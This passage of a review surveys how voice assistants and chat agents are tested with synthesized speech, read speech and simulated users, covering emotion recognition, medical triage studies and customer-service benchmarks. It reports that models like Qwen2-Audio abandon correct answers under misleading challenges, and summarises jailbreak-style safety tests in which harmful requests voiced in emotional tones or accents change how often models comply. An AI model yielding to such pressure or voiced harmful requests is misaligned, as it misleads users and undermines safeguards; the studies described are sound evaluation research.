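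Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem. In *AHELM* (2025), systems that transcribed the speech and then used only the transcript ranked second to fourth on emotion detection, ahead of many models that received the audio. Many of the clips came from television dialogue in which the words revealed much of the emotion.

Information in the voice often reaches the model but doesn't affect its answer. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. A probe could recover the speaker's gender perfectly from one of them, Qwen2-Audio, even though the model often answered with the gender stated in the text.

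Newer models vary a lot in how closely they follow the speaker's voice. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), Chroma labeled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 53.7% of the speaking styles overall, compared with 22.6% for Chroma.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) compared models' accuracy on original recordings with their accuracy on plain synthesized readings of the same words. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or identity, accuracy was higher with the original recording, by an average of 9.8 percentage points for 19 open models and by 27.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

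Part of that gain could come from other differences between human and synthesized speech. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured the gain from adding the original recording to a written transcript. It was 8.0 points for the open models and 23.8 for Gemini. The two measures agree well enough to suggest that Gemini uses the voice more than the open models do.

A plain reading is a useful control for the medical line too. If the assistant transfers both the frightened caller and a flat reading of the same words, the test doesn't show whether it responds to the caller's voice. A test with neutral words, like the fixed sentences in some acted collections, can make the assistant look worse than it would be in real use.

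Text dominance can also make synthesized speech look more realistic than it is. If a model doesn't use vocal cues, it will give similar answers to human and synthesized versions of the same sentence. A developer may take this as evidence that the synthesizer is a good substitute for human speakers, and then get a different result from a newer model that does use those cues.

### When synthesized speech is a good substitute

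*Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speech models distinguish words that differ only in prosody, which is a narrower question than emotion. For example, the English noun "subject" is stressed on the first syllable and the verb on the second. Pitch patterns distinguish words in a similar way in Japanese and Mandarin.

The test uses three recordings. A and B are one speaker's recordings of the two versions of a word, and X is another speaker's recording of one of those versions. The model passes if its representation of X is closer to its representation of the matching version. Sun and colleagues ran this test on every layer of 17 models, with both human and synthesized speech, and checked whether the synthesized speech would lead to the same decisions as the human speech.

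| Language and synthesizer | Agreement on how well each layer does (correlation) | Extra errors from choosing the layer on synthesized speech (percentage points) | Agreement on the ranking of models (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Google | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Mandarin, Google | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| English, Google | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| English, Kokoro | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

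Synthesized speech was a good substitute for human speech when choosing a layer in Japanese and Mandarin, but for ranking models it worked well only in Japanese. The Mandarin estimate was very uncertain, and the correlation for English with Google's voices could easily be due to chance. A loss of 0.76 points also matters more than it seems to, because the middle half of the models fell within 1.7 points of each other in English.

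The choice of synthesizer also mattered. For the same English words, Kokoro was a better substitute for human speech than Google's voices. Sun and colleagues' human speakers read sentences in a studio or, in Mandarin, were professional actors, so this study also compares synthesized speech with other staged speech.

Speech recognition is another case where a synthesized test works for one decision and fails for another. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) synthesized copies of 507 recordings of Turkish volunteers reading aloud. Six speech recognizers ranked in exactly the same order on the copies made with Chatterbox, one of the synthesizers, as on the human recordings. The rankings agreed less well on a second collection.

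Estimating the error rate was harder. Tuncer and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen human recordings would estimate it as accurately as each type of synthesized speech. A standard voice from the synthesizer XTTS matched only nine recordings. Adding the background noise and sound quality of the original recordings raised this to 45. The best combination, a Chatterbox copy of each speaker's voice with the original sound quality, matched 122, with an uncertainty range of 49 to 239.

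Closer voice copies didn't always help. A third synthesizer, VoxCPM2, copied the speakers' voices most closely, and the sentences that were hard to recognise in its speech best matched those that were hard in the human recordings. But its error rate was 10.2 percentage points lower than that of the human recordings, so all 507 copies together were only as useful as three human recordings.

*SCENEBench* (2026), a broader test of audio models, also found that rankings mostly carried over from synthesized clips to human recordings, although accuracy differed. That is encouraging for a developer who only has to choose between two assistants, but these studies didn't test emotion, where the ranking can change. On the human TESS recordings, Ge and colleagues' human-trained version of emotion2vec scored 99.64%, compared with 47.50% for the specialist recognizer C2SER and 22.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.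 On the synthesized copies, C2SER came first with 54.59%, Gemini second with 26.53%, and emotion2vec last.

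## What have voice safety tests shown with synthesized and read speech?

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether software can recognize emotion in speech. Voice safety tests usually measure whether an assistant refuses a spoken harmful request. Refusal depends mostly on the words, so synthesized speech could be good enough for these tests even though emotion recognizers often fail on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and test results, describes the common method. OpenAI converted the prompts from its written safety tests into speech with its own synthesizer, Voice Engine, and played them to GPT-4o. It then transcribed the spoken replies and scored the transcripts with the classifier it already used for written replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies in 95% of the written tests and 93% of the spoken ones. OpenAI concluded that the model's safety training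 on text had carried over to speech. That seems fair, although unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%.

Researchers have reasons besides cost to synthesize speech. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, point out that no collection of real speech combines good recordings, precise labels for harmful content and a balanced mix of speakers. Real recordings also make it hard to separate the effects of speaker, accent, emotion and microphone. With a synthesizer, they could produce 48 versions of each of 700 prompts, differing in gender, accent or emotion. The resulting 33,600 clips are far more than volunteers could reasonably record.

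### What the GPT-4o tests could miss

OpenAI names two weaknesses in its synthesized prompts. A synthesizer can garble some text, such as equations and code, so an apparent mistake by the model may be the synthesizer's. The prompts may also differ from what users would say into a microphone. OpenAI says its tests may not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or other people talking, any of which could change the model's behaviour.

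For safety, the difference between synthesized speech and real users' speech matters more than problems with synthesizing equations, which few people read aloud to a voice assistant. OpenAI checked part of this difference by synthesizing prompts in voices based on 27 English speakers from many countries, and found that the model's safety behaviour didn't vary between them. But Voice Engine produced all of these voices, so the check covers little of how people speak when they are upset.

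Scoring a transcript causes a separate problem because the transcript leaves out how the model sounds. It would not show, for example, that the model answered a frightened caller in a breezy tone. During testing, GPT-4o in rare cases unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The transcript of such a reply could look normal, so OpenAI built a classifier to detect the wrong voice in the audio.

Besides using synthesized speech, OpenAI had more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, test the model. In the last phase, they talked to it in real time through the phone app. Their inputs were still staged, even though real people spoke them.

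### Real users' recordings in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI added natural speech to its tests. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which can both listen while they speak and decide during a pause whether to answer. OpenAI tested them on two sets of prompts. One set was recordings from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. For the other, OpenAI derived the text from its safety policies and synthesized the speech, which let it cover rare situations.

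On the synthesized prompts, both models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category. On the users' recordings, GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance (users becoming emotionally dependent on the model) fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Neither drop was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

OpenAI nevertheless warns that strong results on the synthesized set "may not translate to production behavior". Real users' conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe replies. OpenAI adds that the resulting failures can be subtler and less severe.

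The effect of synthesis itself is also hard to tell, because the two sets differ in their words, conversation histories and how they were selected, as well as in their voices. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the voice by synthesizing the users' own words and running the model on both the original and synthesized recordings, much as researchers had actors re-enact the radio interviews.

Neither set shows how often the models fail in use. OpenAI built the users' set around cases where the older models hadn't responded ideally, so, like the company's Challenging Prompts, it contains natural inputs in a very unusual mix. This choice also favours the new models in the comparison, because the set concentrates on the old models' weaknesses and is less likely to include failures that only the new models have.

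It is also unclear whether the models received the users' recordings, the transcripts or both. OpenAI writes only that it transcribes the recordings and then generates the model's response. If the models received only transcripts, the test kept the users' own words but lost their tone, their hesitation and the background noise.

### Harmful requests in six emotional voices

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested whether emotion in the voice affects safety. They took 520 harmful written requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and synthesized each in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. Each emotion except neutral had mild, medium and strong versions, which made 8,320 clips in total. The wording and the speaker's characteristics stayed the same across the versions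 of a request.

At least three people checked every clip. They qualified by labeling acted recordings with at least 95% accuracy. If they disagreed about a clip's emotion or intensity, the researchers synthesized it again.

Feng and colleagues then played the clips to ten audio language models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply followed the request and gave harmful information. The table shows the percentage of replies that did both, averaged over the three intensities.

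| Model | Written request | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
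| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 22.3 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 |

The tone of voice that produced the highest unsafe rate varied by model. It was angry for MiniCPM-o, disgusted for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and neutral for SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B. Compared with a neutral voice, a fearful voice raised the unsafe rate by more than half a percentage point for four models, lowered it by more than that for two, and made little difference for the other four.

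The choice of voice can therefore change which model looks safer. Qwen2-Audio gave fewer unsafe replies than Gemini 1.5 Flash to angry requests (1.2% against 3.0%) but more to sad ones (2.8% against 2.0%). The rate of unsafe replies still varies much more between models than between emotions, so testing with any of the six voices would identify the same four worst models.

The results for intensity are less clear than Feng and colleagues suggest. For each model, they took the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate and compared its three intensities. Their figures show that five of the ten models did worst at medium intensity, not most of them, as they report. Some differences are also tiny. DeSTA2.5-Audio's rates correspond to six unsafe replies to 520 mildly fearful requests, seven to medium ones and three to strong ones. MiniCPM-o showed a much larger difference and did worst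 at strong intensity, with 18 unsafe replies to mildly angry requests, 19 to medium ones and 88 to strong ones.

Slow speech, rather than emotion itself, may explain some of the differences. Three models did worst with the disgusted voice, though one of them did almost as badly with the happy voice. The disgusted clips lasted 8.35 seconds on average, compared with averages of 6.98 to 7.41 seconds for the other voices. If the models were reacting to the slower speech, a calm but slow speaker would get the same result.

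Some models may also have misunderstood the speech. SALMONN 7B failed to refuse 20% of the written requests and 87% of the spoken ones, but only 28% of its replies to the spoken ones were unsafe. Many of its replies to speech therefore neither refused nor gave harmful help, and in some of these cases the model may have misunderstood the request. Counting every reply without a refusal as a failure would make the model look about three times as dangerous as counting only the unsafe replies.

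### An input staged twice

The emotional voices in this study are two steps away from spontaneous speech. Actors portrayed emotions such as anger in the CREMA-D clips, and the synthesizer, CosyVoice2, then imitated their delivery while speaking different sentences. The acting may have made the anger unlike real anger, and the synthesizer may have changed it again. The people checking the clips would catch one that didn't sound angry, but not one that sounded angry in a way real people rarely do. The researchers kept only clips on which everyone agreed, which also removed the ambiguous voices that are common in natural recordings.

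Feng and colleagues suggest that models may be more vulnerable to "subtle and naturalistic variations" than to exaggerated emotion. Their experiment can't show this, because medium-intensity acting isn't the same as natural speech. Juslin and colleagues found that acted and spontaneous voices still differed when matched for intensity.

The words are a third staged element. AdvBench covers topics such as spam and misinformation, and probably few people would ask for help with spam in a terrified voice. When someone is terrified, the fear usually affects what they ask for as well as how they sound. Using the same words in every voice is the right way to isolate the effect of the voice, but it produces combinations of words and emotion that may almost never occur in real use.

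The study shows that tone alone can change whether some models give a harmful answer, which is reason enough for a developer to test more than one tone. The rates of harmful answers are much weaker evidence about real users, because they depend on the synthesizer, the actors' clips and a set of requests that are all harmful.

### Do human readers get the same results?

Two research groups checked their synthesized tests against human voices. In both cases, people read out the same text that the synthesizer had spoken.

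In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) built SYAUDIO, which tests audio models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The model answers a question, and then the user challenges the answer or suggests another one. As a check, three people each recorded 100 arithmetic questions, and the researchers ran two models on all the versions.

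| | Synthesized | Human average | Range across the three speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini Audio** | | | |
| First answer correct | 95% | 95.7% | 95–97% |
| Correct answers changed after a misleading challenge | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0–2.1% |
| Wrong answers put right after a valid correction | 40% | 37.8% | 33.3–40% |
| **Qwen2-Audio** | | | |
| First answer correct | 47% | 49% | 47–51% |
| Correct answers changed after a misleading challenge | 70.2% | 70.0% | 66.5–73.1% |
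| Wrong answers put right after a valid correction | 23.5% | 29.7% | 25.5–36.2% |

Tests with synthesized and human speech support the same main conclusion, that Qwen2-Audio gives in to misleading challenges far more often than GPT-4o mini Audio. On that measure, the human speakers differed more from each other than their average differed from the synthesizer. The correction rates are less certain. For GPT-4o mini Audio, they are based on at most five wrong answers, and Qwen2-Audio accepted corrections somewhat more often with every human speaker than with the synthesizer.

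Arithmetic is an easy case for a synthesizer, because the tone of voice has no bearing on the answer. The volunteers also recorded only the questions, not the challenge that follows, which is the part of the test that puts social pressure on the model. A person who is really annoyed might deliver that challenge very differently. Yao and colleagues describe the check as a search for obvious artifacts of synthesis and want a broader one with more speakers, accents and recording conditions.

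*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger check, in which six doctoral students each read 246 harmful requests aloud. The readers were a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American. Across 12 models, an average of 21.5% of the replies to these readings were unsafe, compared with 22.1% for a standard synthesized voice.

For ten of the 12 models, the figures for human and synthesized speech were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. SALMONN had the largest gap, with 33.5% for human readers and 38.6% for the synthesizer. The models ranked in the same order on both kinds of speech, although the paper elsewhere gives a lower synthesized figure for GLM-4-Voice, which would make it trade places with the model next to it in the ranking. This is good evidence that a tester can use a synthesizer to compare how well models refuse plainly worded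 harmful requests.

The published human figure for each model combines all six readers, though, so it may hide differences between speakers. With synthesized accents, the average across models hid large changes in individual models. Spirit LM's unsafe rate rose from 27.2% with the standard American voice to about 40% with British, Indian and Australian accents, while SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with a British accent. Yet the average over all 12 models stayed between 22.1% and 24.5% for every accent. A developer testing a single model therefore can't assume that it will behave like the average.

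Text dominance could also explain part of the agreement between human and synthesized speech. A model that responds mostly to the words will respond similarly to any clear reading of a request. If a newer model responds more to the voice, its results could differ more between human and synthesized speech, so each new model needs to be tested with both.

### When a model judges the speech

Synthesis can also affect the scoring. Some testers have an audio model listen to a whole conversation and rate how safe it is. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, gave three such models 100 harmless conversations and asked for a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They then synthesized each turn again, one at a time, with the same words and an imitation of the same voice, and asked for a new score each time.

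Average scores rose by only 0.014 to 0.031, but they rose for all three models, with and without a transcript. Speech recognition errors hardly changed, so Ivry and Watanabe suspect that subtle differences in sound or delivery caused the increase. The shift should mostly cancel out if a tester compares two assistants using the same synthesizer. It could matter more when only some conversations contain newly synthesized turns, or when a score just above a fixed threshold counts as a pass.

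The original conversations were already synthesized, so the experiment compares two synthesized versions and can't show how scores would differ between human and synthesized speech. Ivry and Watanabe note that synthesized speech tends to be cleaner and more regular than real conversation, with fewer hesitations, interruptions and overlapping voices. The shift in scores for real speech could therefore be larger or go in the opposite direction.

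### Testing real distress

The volunteers in the two human-speaker checks read sentences written by someone else. They didn't have to search for words, restart sentences or talk while crying, and they didn't need the model's help. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that JALMBench doesn't fully cover emotional tone. The checks support using synthesized speech in place of read speech, at least for tests like these, but they don't support using either as a substitute for the speech of a distressed caller.

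These tests also measure different failures from the one that worries the developer of the medical line. An assistant that refuses every harmful request can still offer a terrified man an appointment on Thursday instead of urgent help. The 911 experiment by Bartelds and colleagues did test how systems respond to distress, but it used a synthesized crying voice and didn't compare it with a human one.

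None of these studies tests a model's safety on speech that is known to be both spontaneous and emotional. OpenAI's recordings from users come closest, since the speakers chose their own words and some were probably upset. But OpenAI doesn't report results by the speaker's emotion, and its emotional reliance category covers users' dependence on the model, which someone can express in a calm voice.

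The developer could start small with recordings of past callers who have agreed to their use. For each call, the developer would test the assistant with the original recording, a person reading the same words and a synthesized copy. If the assistant transfers the original caller to a nurse but not the copies, or the reverse, the developer will know that the staged versions are misleading for that kind of call. Even the original recording can test only the assistant's first response, because a recorded caller can't answer a follow-up question. This is one reason testers also use simulated users.

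## Do simulated users and role-players reveal the failures real users meet?

Testers can ask a person to play the user, or they can use a user simulator, a language model instructed or trained to act as the user. Simulators are much cheaper, but *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a survey, had already noted in 2018 that dialogue systems tuned too closely to one simulator may work badly with another simulator or with real people.

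Three studies from 2026 gave people and simulators the same tasks, so we can compare the failures each of them ran into.

### Medical advice with a person in between

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use a chatbot to decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

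Each participant imagined having the illness at home, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use anything they normally would, and mostly used a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients.

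| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Only about a third of users named a relevant condition, though a developer who had tested only the models would have expected nearly all of them to. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups didn't differ reliably in how well they chose a course of action.

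Exam questions also predicted users' results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing benchmark questions that mentioned the same conditions as a scenario, while people using that model scored below 20% on the scenario.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users later gave more information.

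The second loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking the correct suggestions than someone choosing at random.

The models caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A tester who tried only one of those wordings could easily have missed the problem.

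All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better when given the scenario directly. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

### What the simulated patients missed

GPT-4o played all the simulated patients and was told to use everyday language, have no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. The simulation revealed part of the problem. The score for naming relevant conditions fell 34 points below the models' own score with simulated patients, and at least 60 points below it with real people.

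The simulated patients were much worse at showing which scenarios would cause trouble. Running one model ten times with the same prompt effectively simulates the same patient ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right about the course of action in all ten attempts or in none, while people varied far more.

Bean and colleagues also fitted a line to the simulated and human scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. These may slightly understate the simulation's usefulness, because simulated scores that jump between 0% and 100% flatten the slope even if they put the scenarios in roughly the right order. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so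 the simulated scores were no use for predicting where people would struggle. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model.

The human participants were also role-playing, working from written descriptions of symptoms they didn't have. Bean and colleagues used scripted cases to limit the risk to participants and make the groups comparable, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real illness. A real patient might try harder to get a good answer, or might be too frightened to explain clearly. Real patients also have to notice their symptoms themselves. The study is strong evidence that people can fail to benefit from much of a model's medical knowledge, but it doesn't measure how large that loss would be for people who are actually sick.

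### Retail tasks in four countries

The other two studies used τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer service agents. A simulator normally plays the customer, following written instructions, while the agent looks up and changes records in a database. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and gives the customer all the information the task requires.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers using different simulators could easily mistake a gap that size for a difference between their agents.

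The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed every time, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of the American participants.

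Chance may explain some of the first result. A task that fails five times in a row probably does so partly by chance, so it would tend to succeed more often in any new test, even with the same simulator. Chance can't easily explain the moderate tasks' drop from 60% to 39%, because the average success rate across the full set was about 68%, and chance would tend to move their rate up towards that average. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

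The overall success rates were much closer than the rates at each level of difficulty. Simulated users averaged 50%, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and American users averaged 45.2%. But the average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 points, ignoring which group did better at each level. Seshadri and colleagues call this measure expected calibration error, and it was larger for some groups of users than for others.

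| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a group of only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from race. The differences in success between countries could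 be due to chance.

A developer who used only the simulator would get one score for everyone and would not learn that the agent failed one group of customers much more often than another.

The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with human customers. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the first group and 62.2% of the second. The human customers misunderstood things or did only part of what the task required, and a good agent would need to cope with that.

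However, some of those customer errors may come from the role-play itself. A participant has to read and remember which shoes an imaginary customer wants to return, but a real customer already knows.

### Customers who are too easy to help

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as the agent on 165 airline and retail tasks, first with 451 people as the customers and then with 31 simulators. The agent failed 36.4% of the tasks with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and the lowest failure rate among them was 22.2%.

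Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and their transcripts suggest why. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often began with a vague request. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to try another approach politely, whereas people were more likely to complain. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's simulated turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's turns, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

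This fits how developers train these models. *OdysSim* (2026) found that some of the models trained most heavily as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at behaving like human customers. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), newer models still revealed too much in their first message and repeated themselves too often.

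But cooperative behaviour may not explain the whole gap in success, since Zhou and colleagues didn't vary it separately from other factors. The agent also did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of their instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour, so a lower score with a simulator doesn't prove that the simulator is more like a person.

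GPT-4o's results also show that an agent can succeed at nearly the same rate with a simulated user as with people, even when the simulated user doesn't communicate like them. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched people's, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. But its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people.

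Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by describing people's habits in its prompt. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points on the 50 tasks they tried.

The participants' judgements of success also often differed from the benchmark's database check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants weren't necessarily right, because a customer can leave satisfied without realising that the agent changed the wrong order. But a test that checks only the database can miss failures that matter to the user, whoever plays the customer.

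### Simulators based on real conversations

One reply to these studies is that their simulators were bad because they drew too little on real users. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *RealUserSim* by using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had GPT-4o turn the writing habits of 7,275 users into instructions, such as to hesitate with "hmm" or leave out full stops, along with examples. A simulator then followed the instructions for one user while doing the assigned task.

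Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a simulated conversation matched the original user's on five features. The average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge already matched about 93% of the time. On the other four features, which concern personality and style, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so most simulated users still didn't match on these.

The new personas also lowered the agent's success on τ-bench, by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, averaged over six simulators. Two of the failures could plausibly happen with real customers. In one, a simulated customer wrote so tersely that the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. In the other, the agent misread a refund demand written in capital letters as a request to cancel.

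A third kind of failure is less convincing. One task required the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant persona agreed to cancel straight away, so the failure was mostly the simulator's. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the agent's success with simulators to its success with real people, so we can't tell from their study whether the harder test was also more accurate.

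The researchers found a good reason not to just tell a simulator how to feel. When told the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o only said it was really upset. The developer of the medical line could likewise get a caricature of panic from one simulator and a calm description of it from another, much as an emotion sounds different depending on the actor's skill.

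In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) studied how simulated users react to a bad system. They collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the tasks to an assistant they had designed to be confusing and unhelpful. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with that assistant.

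The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. One simulator received examples of similar human conversations at each turn, and another was fine-tuned on the conversations. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A simulator with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to a blog post also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

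None of the simulators could pass for a person. A classifier that the researchers trained to recognise human conversations gave them an average score of 0.004 out of 1. But the two based on human conversations reacted more usefully to a bad assistant, which matters more for finding failures than whether a classifier can tell they are simulated.

The measure of frustration is weak, though. A language model estimated frustration from the transcripts, and its ratings correlated only slightly with the participants' own reports (0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Human readers' ratings correlated no better, at 0.12. Meshi and colleagues also leave open whether their simulators would help developers build assistants that work better for real shoppers.

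### More human, or better at predicting failures?

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, directly tested whether more humanlike simulators predict how an agent performs with people. They used 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. They then measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator was from 61%. One of the methods tested was their own, CUE, which also gives a simulator instructions and examples drawn from real conversations.

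| Model playing the customer | No persona | RealUserSim persona | CUE persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 32 points |

RealUserSim's personas improved the estimate with one model and worsened it with the other two. When Kantharuban and Mueller instead matched each persona to the person who had done the task, RealUserSim did worse than no persona with all three models, although it was run without its example messages in that test. Among the customers played by GPT 5.4 Mini, those from another method, PPol, were the hardest for a judge to tell from people. But their success rate was 22 points off, compared with 9 for the same model with no persona.

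Predicting the kind of failure was harder still. Kantharuban and Mueller paired human conversations with simulated ones in which the agent had also caused a failure, and checked whether it had made the same kind of mistake in both. No method's macro-F1 was above 0.24 out of 1. That score gives rare kinds of mistakes as much weight as common ones, but it is still too low for a developer to use these simulators to predict which mistakes a particular customer would meet.

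Other results are more encouraging, especially where researchers trained the simulator on real people's behavior. *ChatBench* (2025) trained a simulator on conversations in which people answered questions with an AI's help. Before training, the simulator couldn't reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions the simulator hadn't seen. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench for its trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. If that figure is comparable with those from Zhou and colleagues, the trained simulator was about as close to people as their groups of people were to each other.

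In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage when they used simulators to train assistants. One assistant practised with a model that was only told to play a user. Its scores with that simulator went up, but in a study with 283 people, it beat the original assistant in 51% of comparisons. An assistant that practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. A developer relying on the first assistant's simulator scores would have expected an improvement that people didn't notice.

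Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages doesn't always make it behave like a real user. In Kantharuban and Mueller's test, the success rate of UserLM, a simulator trained this way, differed from people's by 39 points. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found that most fine-tuned simulators tended to drift off task. They revealed nothing new about what they wanted in 18.6% to 50.5% of their turns, compared with 6.9% for real users. People chatting freely with a bot may not be a good model for a customer who has a specific order to return.

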